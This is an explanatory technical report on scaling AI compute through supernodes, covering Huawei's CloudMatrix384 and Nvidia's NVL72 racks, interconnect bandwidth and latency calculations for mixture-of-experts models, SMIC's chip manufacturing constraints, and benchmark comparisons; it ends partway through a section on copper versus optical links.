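# Scaling AI compute through the whole system: supernodes, interconnects and liquid cooling

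## What a supernode is and why AI systems are built this way

A supernode is an AI computer in which dozens to thousands of processors can read and write one another's memory directly over very fast links. Small supernodes fill a single rack, a tall metal cabinet in a data centre, and large ones fill many. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, sells them, as does the Chinese electronics company Huawei, which also calls them SuperPoDs. Companies build supernodes because the largest AI models need far more memory and arithmetic than one processor offers, and because processors have become harder to improve. Huawei also builds them because export controls cut it off from the most advanced chip factories.

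### Accelerators, memory and number formats

The processors in a supernode are accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs and Huawei calls its own NPUs. Each accelerator is a single package that may hold several dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for supernodes, lists 24 cores on each die and 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is made of stacked memory dies and holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its working data. Each die can read its own HBM at 1.6 terabytes a second, so the whole chip has 128 gigabytes of HBM and a total memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second.

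Manufacturers rate accelerators by peak operations per second, which is the number of arithmetic units times the operations each completes per clock tick times the clock rate. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that a machine with 384 Ascend 910C chips could reach a peak of up to 300 PFLOPS. That comes to about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip.

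To reach this peak at its memory speed, the chip must perform roughly 240 operations for every byte it reads. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word), which is one operation per byte. A chip generating text therefore has to process about 240 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Many real workloads process fewer.

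The peak also depends on how many bits each number uses. BF16 uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the range, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP8 leaves seven bits for the exponent and fraction, usually split four and three or five and two. FP4 has only sixteen possible bit patterns, so practical versions such as MXFP4 use one scale factor for a whole block of numbers. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, less memory and less traffic between chips. They also increase rounding error, so developers often keep the more sensitive parts of a calculation in a longer format.

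Comparing chips' peak speeds means little unless both figures use the same number format, because halving the bits per number typically doubles the peak. Xu said Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, would reach 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4. If going from 16 bits to 8 also doubles the peak, the 950's 16-bit peak is about 0.5 PFLOPS, below that of the older 910C, which has no FP8 mode.

### From peak to delivered throughput

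What a buyer gets out of a machine follows from a simple identity:

delivered throughput = number of chips × peak per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, 100 chips with a peak of 1 PFLOPS each deliver 40 PFLOPS. If the machine grows to 200 chips but utilisation falls to 20%, it still delivers 40 PFLOPS, at about twice the hardware cost. If utilisation falls only to 35%, the larger machine delivers 70 PFLOPS.

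Utilisation tends to fall as machines grow because chips that share a job have to exchange results, and they often stand idle while they do. Suppose a step of work takes 10 milliseconds of arithmetic at full speed and 2 of communication. With twice the chips, the arithmetic takes 5 milliseconds, but the communication may still take 2. The step shrinks from 12 milliseconds to 7, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Over links five times slower, the same step shrinks from 20 milliseconds to 15, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. Real software reduces this effect by overlapping some of the communication with arithmetic, but doesn't remove it. Faster links therefore raise utilisation, the third term of the identity, and that is most of the technical case for supernodes.

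### Scale-up, scale-out and the rack

In an ordinary AI cluster, each server typically holds eight accelerators connected by fast links. These eight chips form a scale-up domain, the group that has the fastest links and direct access to one another's memory. Data for a chip in another server leaves through a network card and crosses the scale-out network, which uses Ethernet or a rival standard, InfiniBand, and runs at a fraction of the speed.

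A supernode extends the scale-up domain beyond a single server. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), these domains now include tens to hundreds of accelerators. The paper describes two benefits. Communication-heavy methods of splitting a model can span more than one server, and accelerators can use CPU memory across the domain as a faster overflow store.

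CloudMatrix384, the cloud service that Huawei runs on its 384-chip machine, uses both kinds of network. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes 48 servers with eight chips each. Huawei's own link, UnifiedBus, connects every accelerator and CPU in the machine. A separate Ethernet-family network, with several times less bandwidth, connects them to chips in other supernodes. Over UnifiedBus, software can address remote memory directly or have a dedicated engine copy up to several gigabytes at a time.

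A supernode and a rack are different units. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the CloudMatrix384 supernode spans sixteen racks, twelve for the servers and four for the switches that connect them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a supernode that fits its 72 accelerators into one rack. A rack full of ordinary eight-chip servers contains several scale-up domains, so it is not a supernode. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026), an account of the theory behind Huawei's design, places the supernode in a series of nested layers that runs from core and package through board and rack to data hall and data centre. It argues that software should divide work along the same boundaries as the hardware.

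Xu said that the 384-chip machine "works like a single computer", which is a fair description of its memory access. But data still takes longer to reach more distant chips, so programmers have to consider where it is stored. For Huawei's newer links, Xu gave a delay of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, which is about 4,000 cycles of a 2 GHz clock.

### How a split model loads the links

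Developers have four common ways to divide a model's work among chips, and they load the network very differently.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across a group of chips, which must then combine their partial results within every layer of the model. These exchanges are large and frequent, and the next calculation usually cannot start until they finish.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Expert parallelism puts these experts on different chips, so every mixture-of-experts layer sends token data to the chips holding the chosen experts and brings the results back. Any chip may need to reach any other, and popular experts create bursts of traffic.

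Pipeline parallelism gives each stage, which is a chip or group of chips, consecutive layers of the model, so data passes only from one stage to the next. This puts little load on the links, but stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the examples. During training, the groups must combine their corrections to the weights. This moves a lot of data, but it happens only once per step, and software can overlap much of the transfer with arithmetic.

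Large training runs combine all four types of parallelism. Engineers usually keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up domain and run pipeline and data parallelism over the scale-out network. With eight chips per domain, this limits tensor and expert groups to eight chips. A supernode allows larger groups because it puts more chips in the domain.

### Physical limits on the single chip

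This effort is more pressing because single chips no longer improve at their old pace. For decades, that pace was partly due to Dennard scaling, named after the engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its clock frequency. If every dimension shrinks by a factor *k*, capacitance and voltage each fall by *k*, while the frequency can rise by *k*. Power per transistor then falls by *k*², as does its area, so a square millimetre of silicon runs no hotter than before.

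This scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size because transistors leaked too much current at low voltages. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 and raising the clock rate by the same factor would double the heat per square millimetre, so designers held clock rates back. Each generation still provides more transistors, but improving speed and efficiency takes more work, and bigger chips now run hotter.

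Lithography limits the size of a die. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon wafer one field at a time, and the standard field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. To go beyond that size, a designer has to join several dies in one package, as Huawei did with the 910C, and the links between them can then limit performance. *StrataCL* reports that the links in the 910C carry up to 540 gigabytes a second, a sixth of the speed of its HBM.

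On-chip memory is another constraint. Accelerators keep the data they need next in SRAM, fast memory on the die itself, but SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking in leading-edge chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a report from the STEEL teardown laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes little or no reduction in cell size in the latest generations from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Data that does not fit in SRAM has to travel to and from HBM or another chip.

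Finer patterns also require more masks, more processing steps and more expensive machines, so each new generation raises the price of a wafer. This increase offsets part of the savings from higher density.

### China's additional limit

Huawei faces all these constraints from a weaker position. It was once one of TSMC's largest customers, but lost that access in late 2020. Its main manufacturer is now SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC's foreign competitors print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have never been available to Chinese buyers. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the Dutch manufacturer ASML may sell China only older systems that print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

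SMIC gets round this by multiplying the lines it prints. The process prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, so the remaining film forms twice as many. A second round doubles them again. The STEEL Team and colleagues inferred that N+3, SMIC's newest process in volume use, starts with a printed pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres and produces transistor fins about 32 nanometres apart.

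The teardown found a respectable density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV. (Names like "7 nm" now denote a generation, not a physical dimension.) *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from the competing laboratory TechInsights, had already classified N+3 similarly, as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. TechInsights found it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

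However, transistor density makes SMIC's process look better than it is. The extra steps raise SMIC's costs and leave less margin for error, and Huawei's Kirin 9030, the phone chip in the SemiAnalysis teardown, is inefficient. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while an Apple low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. That gap reflects Huawei's core designs as well as SMIC's manufacturing, so it doesn't measure how far Ascend accelerators trail Nvidia's.

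By late 2026 Huawei had found a way to fit more transistors into a chip without a finer process. The Kirin 9050 Pro, another phone chip, stacks two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for logic and one for on-chip memory, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). An online analyst cited there thinks the logic die uses the N+3 process and the memory die the older N+2. Huawei claims 55% more transistors per square millimetre at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). That figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, which would make any manufacturer's stacked chips look denser, so it isn't evidence that SMIC has reached 5 nm.

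The SemiAnalysis team estimates that a successor, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, but with higher cost and risk than the last step. Chinese engineers have made working transistors of the 3 nm type without EUV, but Shilov (2026), in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, estimates that a full manufacturing process is years away. The Huawei products now on sale are still in the 7 nm class.

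Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider limited factory capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. James calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry, but that may change, because SemiAnalysis reports that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong.

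SMIC's sales grew again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion, but this figure provides little information about accelerators. The AI-related products its co-chief executive singled out were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC's production matters for supernodes because a strategy of using more chips requires more wafers.

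### Why Huawei and Nvidia took the same road

"We don't have access to advanced process nodes," Xu said in the 2025 keynote, explaining why Huawei had decided to seek breakthroughs by "combining chips". He expected mainland China to trail in manufacturing for a relatively long time, and concluded that its computing power would have to come from the processes it can use. In terms of the identity, Huawei accepts a lower peak per chip, uses more chips and relies on its links to protect utilisation. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, an analyst firm's account of the event, also attributes the strategy to the controls on Nvidia's GPUs and on EUV machines.

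The dates complicate that story a little, because Xu traced the research on UnifiedBus to 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist but before the company lost access to TSMC. Huawei also had decades of experience in telecommunications networks and would have had reason to use it in AI machines anyway. Xu had a commercial interest too, since he was launching products for a company that, he said, plans to make its money in AI from hardware. Still, he reported that more than 300 of the 384-chip supernodes were in use at over 20 customers by September 2025. The far larger Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 chips, had only been announced at that point, with release planned for the fourth quarter of 2026.

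Nvidia faced no foundry ban but moved in the same direction. TSMC makes its chips, but the size of the lithography exposure field limits die size for every chipmaker. The single die in Nvidia's 2022 H100 measured 814 square millimetres, close to that limit. For the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia used a variant of the same 4 nm-class process and put two dies of roughly that size in each package. It also added FP4 arithmetic and enlarged the scale-up domain from the eight chips of a typical server to the 72 of a GB200 NVL72 rack.

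Changes in AI models also made larger scale-up domains more useful. A large mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, and if those chips sit in separate eight-chip servers, much of the token traffic has to cross the slower scale-out network, however good the transistors are. Nvidia can therefore enlarge its scale-up domains and still move to finer processes as TSMC brings them into production, while Huawei has to get more of its growth from the number of chips and the links between them.

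## How many chips to link tightly

A larger scale-up domain needs more switches, cables and power, so it has to add enough throughput to justify their cost. That depends on the model and on how quickly each user needs the output.

The smallest useful group is one that can hold the model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size by dividing the memory that the weights and working data need by the usable HBM on each chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, of which software can use about 64. The weights alone therefore need 13 chips, and Meta runs the model on 16.

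Mixture-of-experts models need more memory for the same amount of arithmetic, because every expert must be in memory even though each token uses only a few. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit in a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026).

Training takes far more chips than this. Xu and colleagues calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days at 40% utilisation would take about 18,500 H100s. But those chips would hold about 145 copies of the model, each on 128 chips, and the copies can combine their corrections over the scale-out network. The size of the domain therefore depends on the traffic inside one copy.

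### The step-time model

A step is one pass through the model. In text generation, each step normally produces the next token for every user being served. Its duration is

step time = computing time + exposed communication time

Computing time includes the time a chip spends reading weights from its HBM. Exposed communication is the part that software cannot overlap with computing. For a single exchange between chips, Xu and colleagues approximate the full communication time, before any overlap, as

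communication time = rounds × fixed delay + bytes per chip ÷ bandwidth

The fixed delay covers starting the transfer, passing through switches and confirming that the data has arrived. Faster links shorten only the second term.

Once software overlaps all communication with computation, more bandwidth no longer shortens the training step. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that training reports list exposed communication, the part that does not overlap with computation, separately from total traffic.

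*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calculates how much bandwidth the company's models need to overlap communication fully with computation. Each token sent to an expert requires 6*hd* operations and 3*h* bytes of traffic, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and *d* is the expert's inner width. That is 2*d* operations per byte, or about 6,100 for the V4-Pro model. Each gigabyte a second of link bandwidth is therefore enough for full overlap at 6.1 trillion operations a second.

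A B200 has a peak of 5,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, so at full speed it would need about 820 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. NVLink 5, the link in B200 systems, carries close to that, at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. A 400-gigabit network card carries 50 gigabytes a second, enough for only 6% of the chip's peak. *DeepSeek-V4* advises hardware designers to aim for this kind of balance between compute and bandwidth instead of raising bandwidth without limit. But the ratio leaves out fixed delays, which matter a great deal when each chip handles few tokens.

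### DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic

DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 share an architecture with 61 layers, nearly all of which have 256 routed experts. The model picks eight of these for each token. It represents a token as 7,168 numbers (its hidden size), sends each number to the experts as one byte and gets it back as two. For each token in each layer, the traffic is:

- to the experts: 8 × 7,168 × 1 = 57,344 bytes
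- back from the experts: 8 × 7,168 × 2 = 114,688 bytes
- in total: 172,032 bytes

Moving one token's data for one layer takes 3.4 microseconds over the network card, at 50 gigabytes a second, and 0.19 microseconds over NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second. If each chip handles 32 tokens per step, it moves 5.5 megabytes per layer, which takes 110 microseconds over the network card and 6.1 over NVLink.

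*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), gives similar estimates of 120.96 and 6.72 microseconds for 32 tokens. These are 10% higher, the net effect of counting nine experts, including one shared expert that every token uses, and rounding the hidden size down to 7,000.

Zhao and colleagues then use these times to estimate the maximum speed at which a user can receive tokens. DeepSeek's software splits the work into two small batches, so that one computes while the other communicates, and the estimate therefore doubles the time per layer. At 50 gigabytes a second, the model's 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits output to 67 tokens a second. At 900 gigabytes a second the limit is about 1,200, a figure they call purely theoretical. Both limits assume that the links run at full speed with no fixed delay, and that the rest of the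 work never takes longer than the communication.

Xu and colleagues instead start from a time budget of 0.5 to 1 millisecond for the exchange. They give each chip 512 tokens and use two bytes per number in both directions. Meeting that budget requires 117 to 235 gigabytes a second. A 400-gigabit network card would take about 2.3 milliseconds for the same exchange.

### Fewer experts on each chip

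A larger domain speeds up expert traffic and spreads the experts over more chips, so each chip reads fewer weights per step.

One DeepSeek-V3 expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 tables of weights, which hold about 44 million weights in total and take up 44 megabytes in FP8. In each layer, each chip holds 32 experts in a group of eight chips and four in a group of 64. With 32 tokens per chip, nearly every expert receives tokens, so each chip has to read the weights of nearly all its experts in every step. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 read HBM at 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. At that speed, reading 32 experts takes 176 microseconds and reading four takes 22.

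These are the resulting times per layer, in microseconds, for three ways of running the model with 32 tokens per chip:

| Arrangement | Reading experts | Moving tokens | Total without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips joined by NVLink | 176 | 6 | 182 |
| 64 chips joined by network cards | 22 | 110 | 132 |
| 64 chips joined by NVLink | 22 | 6 | 28 |

An operator with ordinary eight-chip servers can avoid the slow network or spread out the experts, but not both. Overlapping weight reading with traffic doesn't change the ranking of the three setups, because the longer task still takes 176, 110 and 22 microseconds, respectively. In this example, going from eight chips to 64 within NVLink saves more time by reducing weight reading than by speeding up traffic.

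In the larger group, each weight a chip reads also serves more tokens. An expert receives about eight tokens per step in the group of eight and 64 in the group of 64. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on prompt processing, describes the same effect. The time for an expert layer stays flat up to about 2,000 tokens, because reading weights takes most of the time, and then rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

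Measurements show a real but smaller gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, a paper from Nvidia, ran one layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on groups of different sizes within a GB200 NVL72. This smaller model has 384 experts and uses six per token. The times are again in microseconds:

| Tokens per chip | 8 chips | 16 chips | 32 chips | 64 chips |
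|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| 16 | 66.4 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| 128 | 181.7 | 124.7 | 120.9 | 102.6 |

At 128 tokens per chip, the layer ran 1.8 times faster on 64 chips than on eight, and most of that gain came from the first doubling. DeepSeek's own software, which overlaps traffic and arithmetic within a single program, sped up slightly more, with its time falling from 179 to 87 microseconds.

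### Why the gain flattens

With only one token per chip, a larger group brought no gain, because each chip then reads about six experts' weights, however many it holds. Very large batches also remove the gain, because arithmetic then takes longer than reading weights, and each chip does the same amount of arithmetic in either group. With 2,048 tokens per chip, the DeepSeek-V3 expert calculations take about 290 microseconds at the B200's FP8 peak, longer than reading the weights of even 32 experts.

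Fixed delays limit how short the traffic time can get. With one token per chip, transferring the data alone takes less than a microsecond on NVLink. But Li and colleagues measured 17.4 microseconds for sending it out and back among eight chips with their fastest method, and 47.9 with DeepSeek's communication library. Adding 17 microseconds to each total in the first table cuts the 64-chip domain's advantage over the eight-chip server from 6.5 times to 4.4. Over some 60 layers, those 17 microseconds alone add up to about a millisecond per token.

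Tensor parallelism is even more sensitive to delay. Xu and colleagues consider Llama 3.1 405B producing a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds, with a tenth of that time allowed for communication. Each of the model's 126 layers needs two exchanges, which leaves 4 to 10 microseconds per exchange.

Chips also wait for one another. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) timed about 300,000 exchanges between Nvidia GPUs while fine-tuning four language models. Chips with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-chip domain, waiting for the slowest chip took nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time. The paper attributes 78% of this waiting to small differences in matrix multiplication times. Holding the chips' clock speeds constant reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%.

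Larger groups are more likely to include a slow chip at any given moment, and extra bandwidth doesn't shorten the wait for it. Devraj and colleagues estimate that this wait grows at least logarithmically with the number of chips. To keep communication below 12% of step time, a 72-chip domain would need 3.3 times the bandwidth per chip that current simulators predict. A given amount of switch capacity would then be best used to connect up to 42% fewer chips, with 1.7 times the bandwidth each. These results for large domains come from a model, not from tests on a rack. The model did predict the variation in a 128-chip job, but the size of the effect could differ for text generation, which has much shorter steps than training.

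Expert parallelism also makes the load uneven, because some experts are chosen more often than others. When Li and colleagues simulated skewed choices with 1,024 tokens per chip, the busiest chip did up to 1.9 times its fair share of the expert work, and the whole layer took 50 to 70% longer. Putting fewer experts on each chip makes this harder to avoid, since a chip with six experts is less likely than one with 48 to balance a busy expert with rarely used ones. DeepSeek-V3's operators place copies of the busiest experts on several chips, which helps but uses some of the memory that the larger group freed.

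Some models don't need a large group of linked chips. MiniMax M3 has 432 billion weights, and Quilici and colleagues found that its best setup split the model over two B300 chips, the B200's successor. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, eight-chip servers beat Nvidia's racks on throughput per dollar. SemiAnalysis blames software more than model size. The program that assigned requests to chips became a bottleneck, and nobody had tuned the code for wide expert parallelism on this model. The racks therefore offered little benefit for their higher price, though better software could change that.

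### Racks against eight-chip servers

SemiAnalysis tests these effects on complete systems with InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that plots throughput per chip against speed per user. Serving more users at once raises throughput per chip because each read of the model's weights produces more tokens, but each user waits longer for the next token.

The tests compare 72-chip racks (the GB200 and GB300 NVL72) with eight-chip servers built from nearly the same chips (the B200 and B300). Most of the large setups use separate chips for prefill, which processes the prompt, and decode, which generates the answer.

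*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks the performance of DeepSeek V4 Pro for six weeks after its release. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. At the slower speeds per user, a GB200 rack achieved up to five times the throughput per chip of a B200 server on release day. The rack setup also separated prefill from decode, so the number of tightly linked chips may not explain the whole gap.

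GB300 results improved sharply by late May, when engineers widened the decode groups from eight chips to 16. They also raised the number of prefill workers feeding each group from one or two to between four and 12. Shan and colleagues credit wide expert parallelism as the main cause, but both settings changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. By 6 June the GB300 rack with multi-token prediction, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, was the best system at every speed they analysed. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, it cost $0.156 per million output tokens at 50 tokens a second per user.

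A test of the older R1 from the same period isolates the domain better, because both systems separated prefill from decode and used multi-token prediction. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives these throughputs, in tokens a second per chip:

| Tokens a second per user | GB200 NVL72 | B200 servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
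| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

The pattern matches the step-time model. At 25 tokens a second, each chip serves so many users that arithmetic takes most of the step time, and at 250 it serves so few that a wider group has little to share. In between, the rack's best setups spread the experts over 32 chips.

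The peak of 4.39 times, at 125 tokens a second, is less certain than the rest of the pattern because it comes from a curve drawn between widely spaced measurements. The nearest GB200 tests ran at 91 and 164 tokens a second, where the rack's lead is about 1.7 and 2.3 times, respectively. The rack also costs 13% more per chip-hour, which lowers its peak advantage per dollar to 3.87 times.

SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to Ethernet, where expert traffic takes up to 18 times as long as on NVLink, too long to fully overlap with computation. But none of the B200 setups it lists uses an expert group larger than eight chips, so their expert traffic could stay inside a server. Slow links seem to have hurt the B200 indirectly, by making larger groups unattractive and so leaving each chip with more experts to read.

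That choice seems sensible, because sending expert traffic between servers can reduce energy efficiency. *PALS* (2026), a paper on power management, reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen mixture-of-experts models lost 30% of its energy efficiency when spread over three servers, because expert traffic saturated InfiniBand. Mixtral, whose experts do more arithmetic for each byte they receive, lost 15%.

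In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues introduced a test that replays 393 recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. The median DeepSeek request has 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and the system can reuse stored results for most of the input. On an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis measured 4.1 times as much throughput per chip on the GB300 rack as on B300 servers at 90 tokens a second per user. The ratio fell to 2.9 at 155 tokens a second and 1.5 at 220.

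The best GB300 setups in this test decoded on groups of 32 chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, this raised throughput at mid-range speeds but lengthened the wait for the first token, because more simultaneous sessions brought bursts of new prompts.

The older GB200 rack also beat servers with the newer B300 chip on this model. SemiAnalysis lists the rack as producing 1.9, 2.3 and 1.2 times as many tokens per second per megawatt at three operating points. These ratios may be skewed because SemiAnalysis calculates power differently for systems that separate prefill from decode.

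Racks with the same domain size can perform differently. GB200 and GB300 racks both link 72 chips at the same speed, but the GB300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM per chip, compared with 192. In one DeepSeek V4 Pro test, the extra memory let the GB300 run larger batches, and SemiAnalysis measured 2.83 times as much output per chip at 27 tokens a second per user. At 111 tokens a second in the coding test, SemiAnalysis found the two racks within 1% of each other. Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, also links 72 chips, but Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that engineering samples running R1 delivered 5.4 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt.

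A small domain can even give a single user the fastest answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a test of TileRT, software that runs the whole decode process as one continuous program, which avoids most of the delay between operations. Running GLM-5, another Chinese model, on eight B200s, it reached 340 tokens a second. The best result with conventional software was 181 tokens a second, on a GB300 rack. TileRT serves only one request at a time, so few operators would use it for ordinary traffic.

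### The H800 and the cost of slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with reduced link speeds, whereas a supernode joins many chips with fast links. The chip was the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the United States limited link speeds in 2022. Nvidia cut the NVLink bandwidth from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, counting both directions. That left 200 in each direction, of which Zhao and colleagues could use about 160.

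Each server had eight H800s and a 400-gigabit InfiniBand card for each chip, to make up for some of the loss. In practice a card delivered about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly a quarter of the speed of the links inside a server. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Most expert traffic therefore had to use the slower network between servers.

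The engineers changed the model to suit these links. They split each layer's 256 experts across eight servers, with 32 on each, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. InfiniBand carries one copy of the token to each of these servers, and NVLink passes it on to the chips that hold the token's experts. Each token uses eight experts, so without the limit it could cross the slow network up to eight times instead of four.

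The average saving is smaller than that. If tokens were routed to experts at random, each token would reach 5.3 servers on average. Sending one copy per server would then remove about a third of the transfers, and the four-server limit would remove about a quarter of the rest.

DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training, because the slower NVLink would have slowed that method's constant exchanges the most. It split the layers into 16 pipeline stages instead. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, runs two streams of work in opposite directions, so that one can compute while the other communicates. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this can hide both expert and pipeline traffic completely. In the step-time model, the exposed part of the traffic came close to zero, although the traffic itself remained.

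This left less computing power for the model, because up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores (about 15%) handled communication during training. Zhao and colleagues also describe more complicated communication code, and they ask hardware makers to move this work to dedicated circuits. The routing limit also restricts the model, because a token cannot always go to its eight preferred experts.

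These methods work best in training, where large batches give the processors plenty of computing to do while data moves between them. When the model answers users, DeepSeek has the network cards carry all the expert traffic directly, which frees processor cores for computing. But in this mode its software sends a separate copy of each token to every chosen expert, so it loses the saving from sharing copies within a server. At 50 gigabytes a second, the limit of 67 tokens a second per user still applies. An operator who wants to go much faster needs a domain with faster links or a model that sends less data.

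## Choosing cables, optics and network layout

Links in a scale-up domain use either copper wire or optical fibre. Copper is cheaper, needs less power and fails less often, so engineers use it wherever it can reach. At current speeds it reaches about as far as one rack. Nvidia therefore fits its 72-chip machine into one rack and uses copper throughout, while Huawei's 384-chip machine needs thousands of optical modules.

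### How far copper reaches

Data leaves a chip over lanes, each a pair of wires carrying a stream of bits. The fastest lanes in current machines carry 200 gigabits a second. The signal uses four voltage levels, so each symbol stands for two bits. With overhead for error correction, the transmitter sends about 106 billion symbols a second, and the cable has to pass frequencies up to about 53 GHz.

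Copper cables lose much of the signal at such frequencies. The current concentrates near the surface of the wire, which raises its resistance, and the insulation turns part of the signal into heat. Both losses grow with frequency and compound with distance. A cable that passes a tenth of the signal's power after one metre passes only a hundredth after two. The minimum reach that Ethernet standards set for plain copper cable has therefore fallen with each increase in speed, from 5 metres at 25 gigabits a second per lane to 3 at 50, 2 at 100 and 1 at 200.

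A company that designs the chips at both ends of a cable can run the link somewhat farther. Amplifying chips in the plugs add a few metres but use some power. Neither method can carry a full-speed link across a long row of racks.

Copper cables lose signal much more slowly than the metal tracks on a circuit board, and Nvidia's racks contain thousands of them running at 200 gigabits a second per lane. 林 (2026), in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*, an analysis of Huawei's latest announcements, puts copper's useful reach at only centimetres for chips with terabits of bandwidth. That is roughly right for circuit-board tracks but too low for cables.

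### What an optical link adds

The usual optical link has a plug-in module at each end, in a socket at the edge of the server or switch. The electrical signal crosses the circuit board from the chip to the socket. Inside the module, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the signal and a modulator encodes it in a laser beam. At the far end of the fibre, a second module turns the light back into an electrical signal and cleans it up again. Fibre loses so little light that the link can run for hundreds of metres.

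*一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026), a guide to Huawei's supernodes, says plug-in modules have long been successful because they follow common standards and make repairs easy, since technicians can replace a failed module by itself. But the signal has to travel across the circuit board, which degrades it more as speeds rise.

Engineers compare optical links by energy per bit. A link that uses one watt to carry one terabit a second uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit. According to Nvidia, a plug-in module that carries 1.6 terabits a second uses about 30 watts, or 19 picojoules per bit.

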